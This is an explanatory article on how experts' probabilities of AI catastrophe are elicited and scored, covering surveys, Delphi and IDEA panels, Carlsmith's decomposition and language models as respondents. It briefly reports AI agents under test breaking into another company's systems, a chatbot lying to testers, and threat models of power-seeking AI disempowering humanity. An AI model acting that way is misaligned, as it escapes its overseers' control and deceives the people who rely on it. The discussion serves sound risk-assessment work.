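# Eliciting experts' probabilities of AI catastrophe, and whether vetting the evidence first improves calibration

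## What a probability of AI catastrophe means and how calibration is judged

A probability of AI catastrophe is a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a very large harm, such as the death of a tenth of humanity, before some date. Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters have published many such estimates, ranging from near zero to near one. They often use the informal name p(doom), the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can calculate the probability from past records, and anyone who wants an estimate has to ask people. Expert elicitation means asking experts by a planned procedure. One proposal for improving it is to have participants vet the evidence first, by challenging everything an estimate might rest on and throwing out what is weak before anyone gives a number. The usual standard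 for judging whether this improves the estimates is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen.

The subject reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both of racing towards systems they could not control. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied in public that AI might indeed wipe out humanity. CBS News quoted his estimate, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. In a follow-up he called the risk from current models "low", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. He was worried that systems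 that improve themselves could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds.

Much of the criticism was about the number itself. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that the public takes "10%" from someone with Hubinger's title as an expert estimate, although no field has a track record of predicting extinction by AI. A columnist at Talking Points Memo, in *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, was harsher about people who attach probabilities to things they have no framework for. Even Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks who puts his own probability at 10% to 20%, seems to agree. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, quotes him as saying that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Harford (2026), in *The problem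 with P(doom)*, asked what a sensible estimate would look like, which is a fair question with a partly technical answer.

### What kind of number it is

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) compares two common meanings of probability. A frequentist probability describes how often something happens over many repetitions, as when an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers. A subjective probability is a degree of belief. Someone whose probability of AI catastrophe is 10% is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing a red ball, blindfolded, from a bag of 10 red balls and 90 white ones.

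Hubinger's figure can only be a subjective probability, as he more or less concedes with the words "I personally think". It can still be criticized. Beard and colleagues hold that a person who states a subjective probability owes others the reasons for it, so that they can challenge or update it. The rules of probability also constrain such figures, but only weakly. Nobody can consistently think extinction is more probable by 2030 than by 2036, or more probable than a wider class of disasters that includes it. But one person can say 1% and another 50% without either breaking a rule.

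### The question behind the number

People who exchange p(doom) figures have often answered different questions. Hubinger's estimate was for a fairly definite event, the death of all humans within ten years, but news coverage changed the details. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) moved the deadline to 2030 and credited the forecast to a "whistleblower". The summary of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) uses "this decade", while the article uses "within the next decade". L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* kept the ten years but attributed the estimate to Coxon.

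The slip in the date matters because a 10% chance over the whole decade would mean about a 4% chance by mid-2030 if the risk were spread evenly across the ten years. Hubinger is worried about systems that nobody has built yet, which would put more of the risk late in the decade and leave less than 4% before mid-2030.

The event being forecast also varies between experts. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which is broader than Hubinger's event. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a long-standing alignment researcher, backed the warning but spoke of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". People could permanently lose control of AI without everyone dying. Sources also disagree about what the much-quoted 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs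 Anthropic, refers to. Scribner gives it as the top of a range for "a catastrophic outcome", while the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives it as a probability of human extinction.

A probability of AI catastrophe depends heavily on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts about harms of two sizes, both by 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute's own account, reports a median of 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and 2% for a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Without their thresholds, the two figures would seem to come from experts who sharply disagree. A separate panel of 272 experts used a threshold in between: more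 than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that this panel put 18 of 24 types of AI risk above 10% by 2030. A headline can call that a probability of catastrophe too, although an event that meets the threshold through financial losses alone might kill nobody.

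Conditions are easier to overlook. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its experts to suppose that AI progress up to 2030 would be slow, or that it would be rapid. The median for the larger catastrophe by 2050 was 1% in the slow case and 5% in the rapid one. An unconditional probability is an average of such conditional ones, weighted by how probable each condition is:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if rapid) × P(rapid) + P(catastrophe if not rapid) × P(not rapid)

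An expert might put the probability of AI catastrophe at 5% if AI progress is rapid and 1% otherwise. If she thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance, her overall probability must be 2%. A colleague who shares both conditional estimates but gives rapid progress a 75% chance must say 4%. Their overall probabilities differ by a factor of two only because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Even carefully vetted evidence about how dangerous AI is would not close that gap.

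Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread as causal ones, a known flaw that Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes. An expert who gives a 5% probability of catastrophe "if progress is rapid" is estimating the risk in worlds where progress turns out to be rapid. Those worlds may also differ in other ways, such as having weaker regulation or a fiercer race between states. A government therefore can't infer from the 5% how much slowing progress would reduce the risk.

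People who give a probability of catastrophe also often leave out the condition "if nothing is done". Beard and colleagues generally assume that people will keep reducing a risk about as much as they did when it was assessed, and they suspect that this "business as usual" assumption overstates future risk. In the 272-expert study, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five once the researchers modelled cost-effective countermeasures. This makes such forecasts hard to score later, because a warning that frightens people into acting can lower the risk it describes and then look like a false alarm.

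### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that many pundits make predictions too vague for anyone to hold them to account. According to Harford, Tetlock addressed this by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Once the deadlines have passed, researchers can compare the probabilities with the outcomes. Harford notes that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is that everyone will die.

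A forecaster is well calibrated if about 10% of the events to which she gave a 10% probability happened, about 60% of those to which she gave 60% happened, and so on. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, so a single forecast of 10% is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated, whether or not the event happens.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. If it rains on a fifth of the days in a town, a forecaster who says 20% every morning has perfect calibration but does not help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. His forecasts lack resolution, which measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not.

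The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, captures both. Code each outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the difference between forecast and outcome, square it, and average over all N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and saying 50% to everything scores 0.25. To see where a score comes from, group the forecasts by the probability stated, and the score splits exactly:

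Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

- Calibration error is the squared gap between the stated probability and the share of events that happened, averaged over the groups in proportion to their size.
- Resolution is the squared gap between each group's share of events and the share in the whole set (the base rate), averaged in the same way. It carries a minus sign because more of it is better.
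- Base-rate uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate. It depends on the events alone, and no forecaster can change it.

Suppose three forecasters face the same 100 events, of which 20 happen. Ann gives every event a 20% chance. Ben can partly tell which events are more likely. He gives 80 of them a 10% chance, and 8 of those happen. He gives the other 20 a 60% chance, and 12 of those happen. Cora sorts the events into the same two groups as Ben but is overconfident, so she says 5% where he says 10% and 80% where he says 60%.

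| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Cora | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Cora has worse calibration than Ann but still beats her, because knowing which events are likely matters more here than getting the percentages exactly right. A procedure could therefore improve calibration but make the forecasts worse overall, or the reverse. Anyone who claims that vetting improves estimates needs to specify which measure improves.

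### How evidence enters an estimate

A source of evidence is anything an expert relies on for an estimate: an experiment, an incident, an argument, an analogy, other people's opinions. Bayes' rule gives the effect that a source ought to have, and it is simplest in odds. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then one multiplication:

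posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the expert's odds before considering the source. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Consider an incident from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An expert starts at 10% for some defined catastrophe. She judges, let us say, that an incident like this had a 60% chance of occurring by now if AI is on course for catastrophe, and a 20% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 3, the odds go from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, and her probability rises to 25%. A colleague might answer that test systems break out of badly built enclosures in safe worlds and dangerous ones alike. For him the ratio is close to 1 and the incident changes almost nothing. (The figures are invented;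 real experts rarely state theirs, which is part of the trouble.)

Vetting means asking a fixed set of questions about each source before elicitation, then keeping, discounting or discarding it. Discarding a source gives it no weight, which means a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 in the formula, so the expert above would return to 10%. Discounting a source reduces its weight according to its reliability, which moves the ratio part of the way towards 1. Suppose she decides there is an even chance that the published accounts of the incident are misleading, and that misleading accounts like these would appear 40% of the time whether or not catastrophe is coming. Averaging the two possibilities, the probability of the evidence is 50% if catastrophe is coming and 30% if it is not. The ratio drops from 3 to about 1.7, and her estimate becomes about 16%.

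So one incident supports 25%, 16% or 10%, depending on the result of the vetting. Discarding the incident is a strong claim, because it sets the likelihood ratio to exactly 1. A poor source can still carry some information, and then a ratio of 1 is a mistake, though perhaps a small one.

To combine evidence from several sources, a forecaster multiplies their likelihood ratios, provided that each ratio accounts for what the earlier sources have already shown. Three colleagues who all took their view from the same essay should count as roughly one source. Catching such double counting is one of the more plausible things vetting could do.

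Vetting the evidence can't do much about the prior. If one expert starts at 1% and another at 50%, and both agree that the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3, they end at about 3% and 75%. In most sciences, further evidence would gradually remove this difference, but Beard and colleagues point out that evidence about existential risk is sparse, so priors matter disproportionately. Following Bayes' rule makes a person's beliefs consistent with each other, but it doesn't guarantee calibration, because consistent beliefs can still be far from how often events actually happen.

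### Moving, narrowing and calibrating

Suppose a panel vets its evidence and then lowers every forecast in a large set from 20% to 10%. If 10% of the events happen, the squared calibration error falls from (0.20 − 0.10)² = 0.01 to zero. If 30% happen, it rises from (0.20 − 0.30)² = 0.01 to (0.10 − 0.30)² = 0.04. The same vetting of the same sources therefore improves calibration if fewer than 15% of the events happen and worsens it if more do, and the panel can't tell from the vetting session which will be the case.

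Agreement among experts doesn't show that they are well calibrated either. Two experts might start at 5% and 35%, then both move to 10% after vetting the evidence. Measured against the actual frequency of such events, their average squared error starts at 0.0325 whether that frequency is 10% or 30%. After vetting, it falls to zero if the frequency is 10% but rises to 0.04 if it is 30%. This narrowing is easy to mistake for progress because a panel can see its estimates converge that day, while the outcomes arrive years later or never.

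Vetting can also harm forecasts in ways that calibration doesn't measure. If Ben had discarded the source that let him tell likely events from unlikely ones, he would have had to forecast 20% for every event, as Ann does. His calibration would still be perfect, but his Brier score would worsen from 0.12 to 0.16.

Whether vetting is worth doing for AI catastrophe depends on whether challenging the evidence makes estimates more accurate where someone can check them, and on whether anyone can measure calibration for an event that has not happened. People who think vetting improves calibration argue that weak sources push estimates away from the true frequencies, so removing them brings the estimates back. Others agree that vetting removes bad evidence but deny that this calibrates the estimates, which still depend on the prior and on how each expert turns the remaining evidence into a probability.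 A third camp, drawing on arguments like those in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay reposted in 2026, holds that no procedure can calibrate these probabilities, because there are no comparable past cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from.

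## How researchers' estimates are elicited and what they say

The simplest way to get a researcher's probability of AI catastrophe is to ask in an interview. After Coxon's resignation, the nonprofit Palisade Research filmed 22 people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and put the first 12 interviews online. SMARTmania's Czech report on the series, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, includes some of the answers. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half, comparing it to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high.

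Palisade admits that its sample is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, and most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say. More structured methods are designed to control who answers, exactly what question they answer, and what they see before they give a number. These methods don't all control the same things, which is one reason their results are so hard to compare.

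### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known surveys. Its *FAQ* on methods lists four, from 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The group's *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says the third survey, in October 2023, kept its questions nearly identical to those of earlier years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the respondents as 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues.

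One question asked researchers how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". It set no deadline and included futures in which everyone survives but people permanently lose control. The 1,321 researchers who answered this wording gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, figures that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) repeats for comparison with its own survey. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers, so the same responses can be quoted as either 5% or 16%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

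The wording of the question also affects the answers. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and co-authors report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* breaks this range down by question. The lowest share, 38%, comes from a question about how good or bad advanced AI would be for humans, which gave human extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome. For the questions that named extinction or disempowerment directly, the shares ranged from 41% to 51%. Perhaps people give catastrophe less probability when the question also asks about good outcomes.

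The median was also 5% for a version of the question limited to the next 100 years. (These figures are medians, although IFLScience calls them means.) The medians may match because researchers expect nearly all the risk to fall within a century, or because they don't pay much attention to dates when they answer.

The effect of wording on timing was much larger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date for human-level AI moved by more than 69 years when the question was about the full automation of labour instead of machines that match human performance. The two events are not quite the same, but it is hard to believe that researchers expect such a long gap between them. Estimates of catastrophe depend on when researchers expect powerful AI to arrive, so some of this instability probably carries over.

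A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) noted its 15% response rate and suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI risk had been less likely to open the survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that respondents may also be unusually optimistic about what the field can achieve. That optimism could raise or lower their estimates of catastrophe, since someone who expects AI to become very powerful has more to hope for and more to fear. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* attributes the exaggeration to the framing of the extinction question, and links the survey to effective altruism, a movement that has come to treat AI as a threat comparable to nuclear weapons.

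Selection can greatly affect survey estimates. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly changed version of the AI Impacts question. Their median fell in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' median. Self-selection probably explains part of the gap, since people who attend an event on AI risk are likely to be worried about it already. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* offers several other explanations, including more than two years of AI progress between the surveys and an added parenthesis about "unimpeded" development.

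AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. SMARTmania reports that the 1,489 answers on extinction or permanent severe disempowerment had a median of 10% and a mean of 18%, and that about a tenth of those contacted took part. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in what appears to be the same survey, a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more.

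The median doubled in 14 months, but the mean rose by less than two percentage points, so concern may have risen less than the change in the median implies. People favor round numbers, so many answers cluster at 5% and 10%, and the median can move from one to the other when only a few respondents change their minds. A lower response rate might also have changed who was in the sample. Despite its later publication date, the survey records opinion from before the AI progress of 2025 and 2026.

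### Splitting the question into steps

A survey answer doesn't show the reasoning behind it. One remedy is decomposition, in which a person splits the catastrophe into steps, estimates the probability of each, and multiplies them. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, published in 2021 by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The catastrophe he considered, AI systems permanently taking power from humanity by 2070, happens if six premises all hold. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming that the earlier ones are true.

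| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic situation | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
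| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage (over $1 trillion, say) | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded this to about 5%, then in 2022 raised his estimate to above 10%. Modest changes to the premises can produce an increase of that size. If each 65% becomes 75%, the 80% becomes 92%, each 40% becomes 46% and the last premise stays the same, the product is 10.4%. (This is an illustration, not Carlsmith's own account of why he moved.) Hardly anyone could say with confidence whether 40% or 46% is the better number for the third premise, yet similar differences across five premises double the estimate.

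The same arithmetic makes long chains prone to bias. Errors in the six estimates partly cancel if some are too high and others too low, but they compound if all are slightly too low. Understating every premise by a tenth of its value, for example, lowers the result from 5.1% to 2.7%. We might expect people to err on the low side, because few of us like to say 95% about anything in the future, and because it is hard, when estimating the fifth premise, to properly imagine a world where the first four have already come true. A chain also omits other routes to a similar end, such as a government deliberately using AI to seize permanent control. On the other hand, a detailed story can seem more likely than it is, which could push estimates too high.

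Decomposing an estimate into premises helps someone vet evidence by showing which premise each source affects. An experiment on whether training can remove power-seeking bears on the third premise and hardly at all on the second. If an expert discards that experiment and lowers her figure for the third premise from 40% to 20%, her total falls by half, to about 2.6%, and a critic can see exactly why. The critic couldn't trace the change this way if she had given only an overall estimate of 5%.

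### Delphi studies

Carlsmith's estimate is one person's, whereas the Delphi method collects estimates from many experts and lets them learn from one another without meeting. Each expert first answers alone and gives reasons. The organisers remove the names and send everyone the spread of answers and the reasons. The experts then revise or keep their answers, and the organisers repeat the exchange for a planned number of rounds. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to the panel's most eminent member. Exchanging reasons also reveals when experts disagree only because they have read a definition differently.

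The study of 272 experts that put 18 of 24 AI risks above a 10% chance of catastrophe was a Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). Its three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them. The organisers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them took part. The other participants volunteered or came through professional networks. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications. According to MIT's summary of the project, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, risk managers from large companies and government policymakers.

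Each expert saw definitions of 24 risks and rated only those they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they distributed 100 points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. Placing 20 points on "catastrophic" meant giving that outcome a 20% probability. They did this once assuming that nobody would introduce further measures against AI risks, and once assuming that companies and governments would make practical, cost-effective efforts.

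The team counted more than a million deaths, or financial losses above $100 billion, as a catastrophe. The financial threshold was $10 billion until a pilot test, when the team raised it because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. For some risks, the threshold is therefore roughly ten times the present annual damage.

Assuming no further measures, experts gave the highest probability of catastrophe, 21.5%, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons design or spreading copies of themselves. Weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21%, then the concentration of power at 18%. Assuming practical countermeasures, the first two estimates fell to 12%, and the estimate for misalignment, the risk closest to Hubinger's worry, fell from about 17% to 9%. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%. The description of the countermeasures was deliberately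 brief, so experts may have pictured quite different policies.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability that at least one of the 18 risks would cause a catastrophe, and they warn against inferring it from these numbers. If each risk independently had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. But the categories overlap (an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities), and catastrophes are likely to occur together.

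The figures are also means, which a minority of very worried experts can pull up, as in the AI Impacts survey. The published 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows roughly how much the panel's average might change with a different set of similar experts, not how low or high the risk itself could be.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They describe their results as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and note that their participants are specialists without a forecasting record. They also suspect that people who volunteer for a study of AI risks, and then rate the risks they specialise in, are more worried than most. They report that their estimates agree with those on forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but this is a loose standard that would allow one estimate to be 2% and the other 20%.

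### A standing panel of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel in repeated waves. Its estimates for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years come from the ninth wave, in May and June 2026. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans in both cognitive and physical tasks.

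| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute says rapid progress raises the risk about fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. In their written reasons, even the optimists on the panel agreed that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, which partly explains why speed matters to the panel. The panelists disagreed about whether a disaster would ever grow to this size. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into protective rules first.

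The institute also asked about catastrophes of this size from any cause. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the probability at 15% by 2100 and attributed two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow scenario, the share attributed to AI was about 30%. Forecasters disagreed about AI's share partly because they disagreed about what it means for AI to cause a catastrophe. Those with high figures argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to disaster that it's hard to imagine one without it. Others saw risks such as a natural pandemic or a nuclear war (these examples are not the institute's) as largely separate from AI. Panelists could therefore agree about all the evidence and still give different shares because they classify disasters differently.

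For 2030, the Delphi panel's estimate was 21.5% for one risk alone, while this panel's was at most 1% for AI as a whole. Most of the gap could be because the panels considered different events. This panel's question required the deaths of a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people. That is about 800 times the Delphi study's threshold for deaths, and a loss of $100 billion would count only in the Delphi study. Saeri and colleagues make a similar point about earlier forecasting tournaments, whose 2030 estimates for a catastrophe with 800 million deaths were between 0.01% and 0.35%. Nobody has measured how much of the difference would remain if both panels answered the same question.

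### The IDEA protocol

IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a modified Delphi procedure. Experts study the question and make a private estimate, discuss it with one another, and then make a second private estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically, so the group doesn't need to agree. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and make the experts think harder.

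When the unknown is a quantity, organisers who follow the protocol usually ask each expert four things in a fixed order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The expert gives the extremes first so that she considers how she might be wrong before settling on a number. Researchers usually omit the fourth question when they ask for the probability of a single event.

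Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried the protocol on a much narrower question than human extinction. They considered one step in a hypothetical cybercrime group's attack on a large American company, the creation and installation of malware. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated that the group would succeed at this step 25% of the time without AI. The new experts estimated how much a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, would raise that figure.

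Murray and colleagues took their evidence from Cybench, a set of security puzzles that researchers use to test AI models. Each puzzle's difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. They chose five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked the experts how likely the criminals were to succeed with a model's help, "assuming that this specific task is the hardest task that the LLM can solve". Each expert gave a single probability rather than a range. The experts had seven and a half minutes per puzzle to read and make a first estimate, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise.

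The combined results were unsurprising. For the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, the probability rose from 25% to between 30% and 35%. For a model that could solve the hardest puzzles, it rose to between 40% and 65%. Those older models are now history, but the changes between the first and second estimates are still instructive. The experts worked in two groups that did not hear each other's discussions. These are the group averages for the first four puzzles, calculated from the individual estimates in the paper's appendix:

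| Fastest human solution | Group A, before and after discussion | Group B, before and after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30% → 28% | 42% → 27% |
| 42 minutes | 43% → 42% | 27% → 28% |
| 123 minutes | 40% → 39% | 30% → 30% |
| 244 minutes | 52% → 58% | 34% → 33% |

The large fall in the first row came from one expert, who went from 75% to 30%. The first answer was probably a misunderstanding, because 75% is a strange estimate for a model that can solve only the easiest puzzle, and Murray and colleagues mention that some participants misread the early questions. They excluded two other experts for this reason. Clearing up such errors is a benefit of discussion, but it is unrelated to the quality of the evidence.

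The last row is more worrying. Before the discussion, the three remaining members of Group A gave estimates from 40% to 60%, and the two remaining members of Group B gave 35% and 32%. Afterwards, everyone in Group A was at 55% or 60%, and both members of Group B were at 33%. Estimates within each group had moved closer together, but the gap between the groups had grown from 18 to 25 percentage points. Five people are too few to establish much, but this is a concrete case of groups converging on different answers, at most one of which can be right.

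Group A thought that many criminal groups lack technical skill, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought the puzzles were too isolated and tidy to reveal much about real malware, which has to work in messy conditions. In effect, both groups had vetted the same evidence, informally and in five minutes, and reached different conclusions. In Bayesian terms, Group A gave the Cybench results a high likelihood ratio, while Group B gave them one close to 1, which nearly discards them. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of this sort wouldn't help. They would prefer tests closer to the real harm, such as experiments that measure how much better people do at an attack with a model's help.

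*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) combines IDEA with decomposition. Analysts choose a scenario and split it into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage per attack. They first estimate these quantities for attackers who don't use AI. Experts then estimate how much each quantity would change if the attackers used an AI with a given benchmark score, stating a most likely value and a range. A computer draws values at random from those ranges many thousands of times and multiplies them together each time. The result is an estimate such as (to invent an example) "a 10% chance of more than a billion dollars of damage a year".

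The method's main advantage is that people could check its predictions. If the model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and next year's losses barely change, the model was wrong. Murray, Barrett and their co-authors have tested the method mostly on cybercrime but also intend it for loss of control over AI, which they acknowledge has few records to check against.

### Language models as respondents

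Few people know both AI and a field such as malware, and those who do are busy. Murray, Barrett and their co-authors therefore also explore using LLMs as estimators, after comparing the models' answers with those of human experts. In November 2026, Kauk put the AI Impacts question on extinction or disempowerment, word for word, to hundreds of models. His analysis covers 241 of them, from 33 developers. Each model had to return a probability, a 90% interval, the most likely cause from a list of four, and a short explanation. He ran every model five times at each of its reasoning settings, without web access.

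The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation of the human researchers' answers was five times as large. In 88% of the answers, the chosen cause was loss of control over AI. The answers of models released after early March 2026 were closer together than those of older models, but not higher. More expensive models gave higher answers, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed the estimate and mostly raised the top of the interval.

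Kauk doesn't think the 241 models reached their answers separately, which makes their agreement less impressive. They learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably include earlier surveys and commentary on them, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Their median matches the one from AI Impacts' latest survey, but copying can't fully explain the match, because at least half the models came out months before those results did.

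The study also shows that a respondent can give a probability, an interval and a fluent justification on demand. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether they still answer 10%, a test that would be similar in spirit to vetting but can't be done with human experts.

### The evidence behind the answers

All these designs control the question more tightly than an interview does. They differ in the material they give participants to consider, and few of the organisers examined that material beforehand.

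| Design | What participants had to go on | Checks before the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys | The questions and their own prior knowledge | None on respondents' evidence |
| Carlsmith's decomposition | Arguments he had collected himself | His own judgement as he wrote |
| Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues | Definitions and a severity scale, then other experts' ratings and comments | A pilot test of the scale with six experts |
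| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Descriptions of slow and rapid progress, and their own knowledge | None reported for the evidence |
| IDEA workshop by Murray and colleagues | A file on each puzzle, the 25% starting figure, then other experts' estimates and arguments | A creator of Cybench reviewed the files |
| Kauk's study of 241 models | The question, four possible causes and whatever the models had learned in training | None on the training data |

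The only checks were for clarity and accuracy. The creator of Cybench could confirm that a file described a puzzle correctly, but the two groups disagreed about whether the puzzle was evidence about real attacks, and nobody settled this before the experts gave their numbers. The 25% starting figure got even less scrutiny. It was itself an estimate by forecasters, and every later number in the workshop builds on it. If the true figure were 5%, the final estimates would probably all be too high, however well the experts had judged the puzzles.

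In Delphi and IDEA, unlike in surveys, participants also see one another's opinions and can treat them as evidence. Saeri and colleagues showed their panel charts of everyone's ratings, along with the comments and summaries of them. If 60 colleagues cluster around 20%, the chart looks the same whether they reached that figure independently or had mostly read the same report. Someone vetting this evidence would have to ask each of the 60 what their estimate was based on. The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to this in its 2022 persuasion tournament and 2023 adversarial collaboration, where forecasters argued directly over the reasons for their estimates. None of the designs in the table included a step where participants agreed, before giving a number, on which sources to disregard.

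## How sources of evidence are challenged and discarded before elicitation

AI forecasting has no standard procedure for vetting evidence. Seismologists, doctors and safety engineers have developed procedures for their own problems, and a version for AI catastrophe that borrowed from them might have seven steps:

1. Fix the event and the deadline, then list every source that anyone's estimate might rest on, including reasons to expect no catastrophe.
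2. Write down what each source's supporters take it to show.
3. Challenge the source on its reliability, its relevance, its independence from the others and its power to tell the hypotheses apart.
4. Keep, discount or discard it by a rule that everyone accepted beforehand.
5. Record the decision and the reasons.
6. Ask each participant privately for a probability, based on the sources that remain.
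7. Ask again with the discarded sources restored.

The second step matters because people cite the same source for very different claims. An experiment in which a chatbot lies to its testers may be excellent evidence that the chatbot can lie in those conditions, but weak evidence that future AI systems will deceive the people in charge of them.

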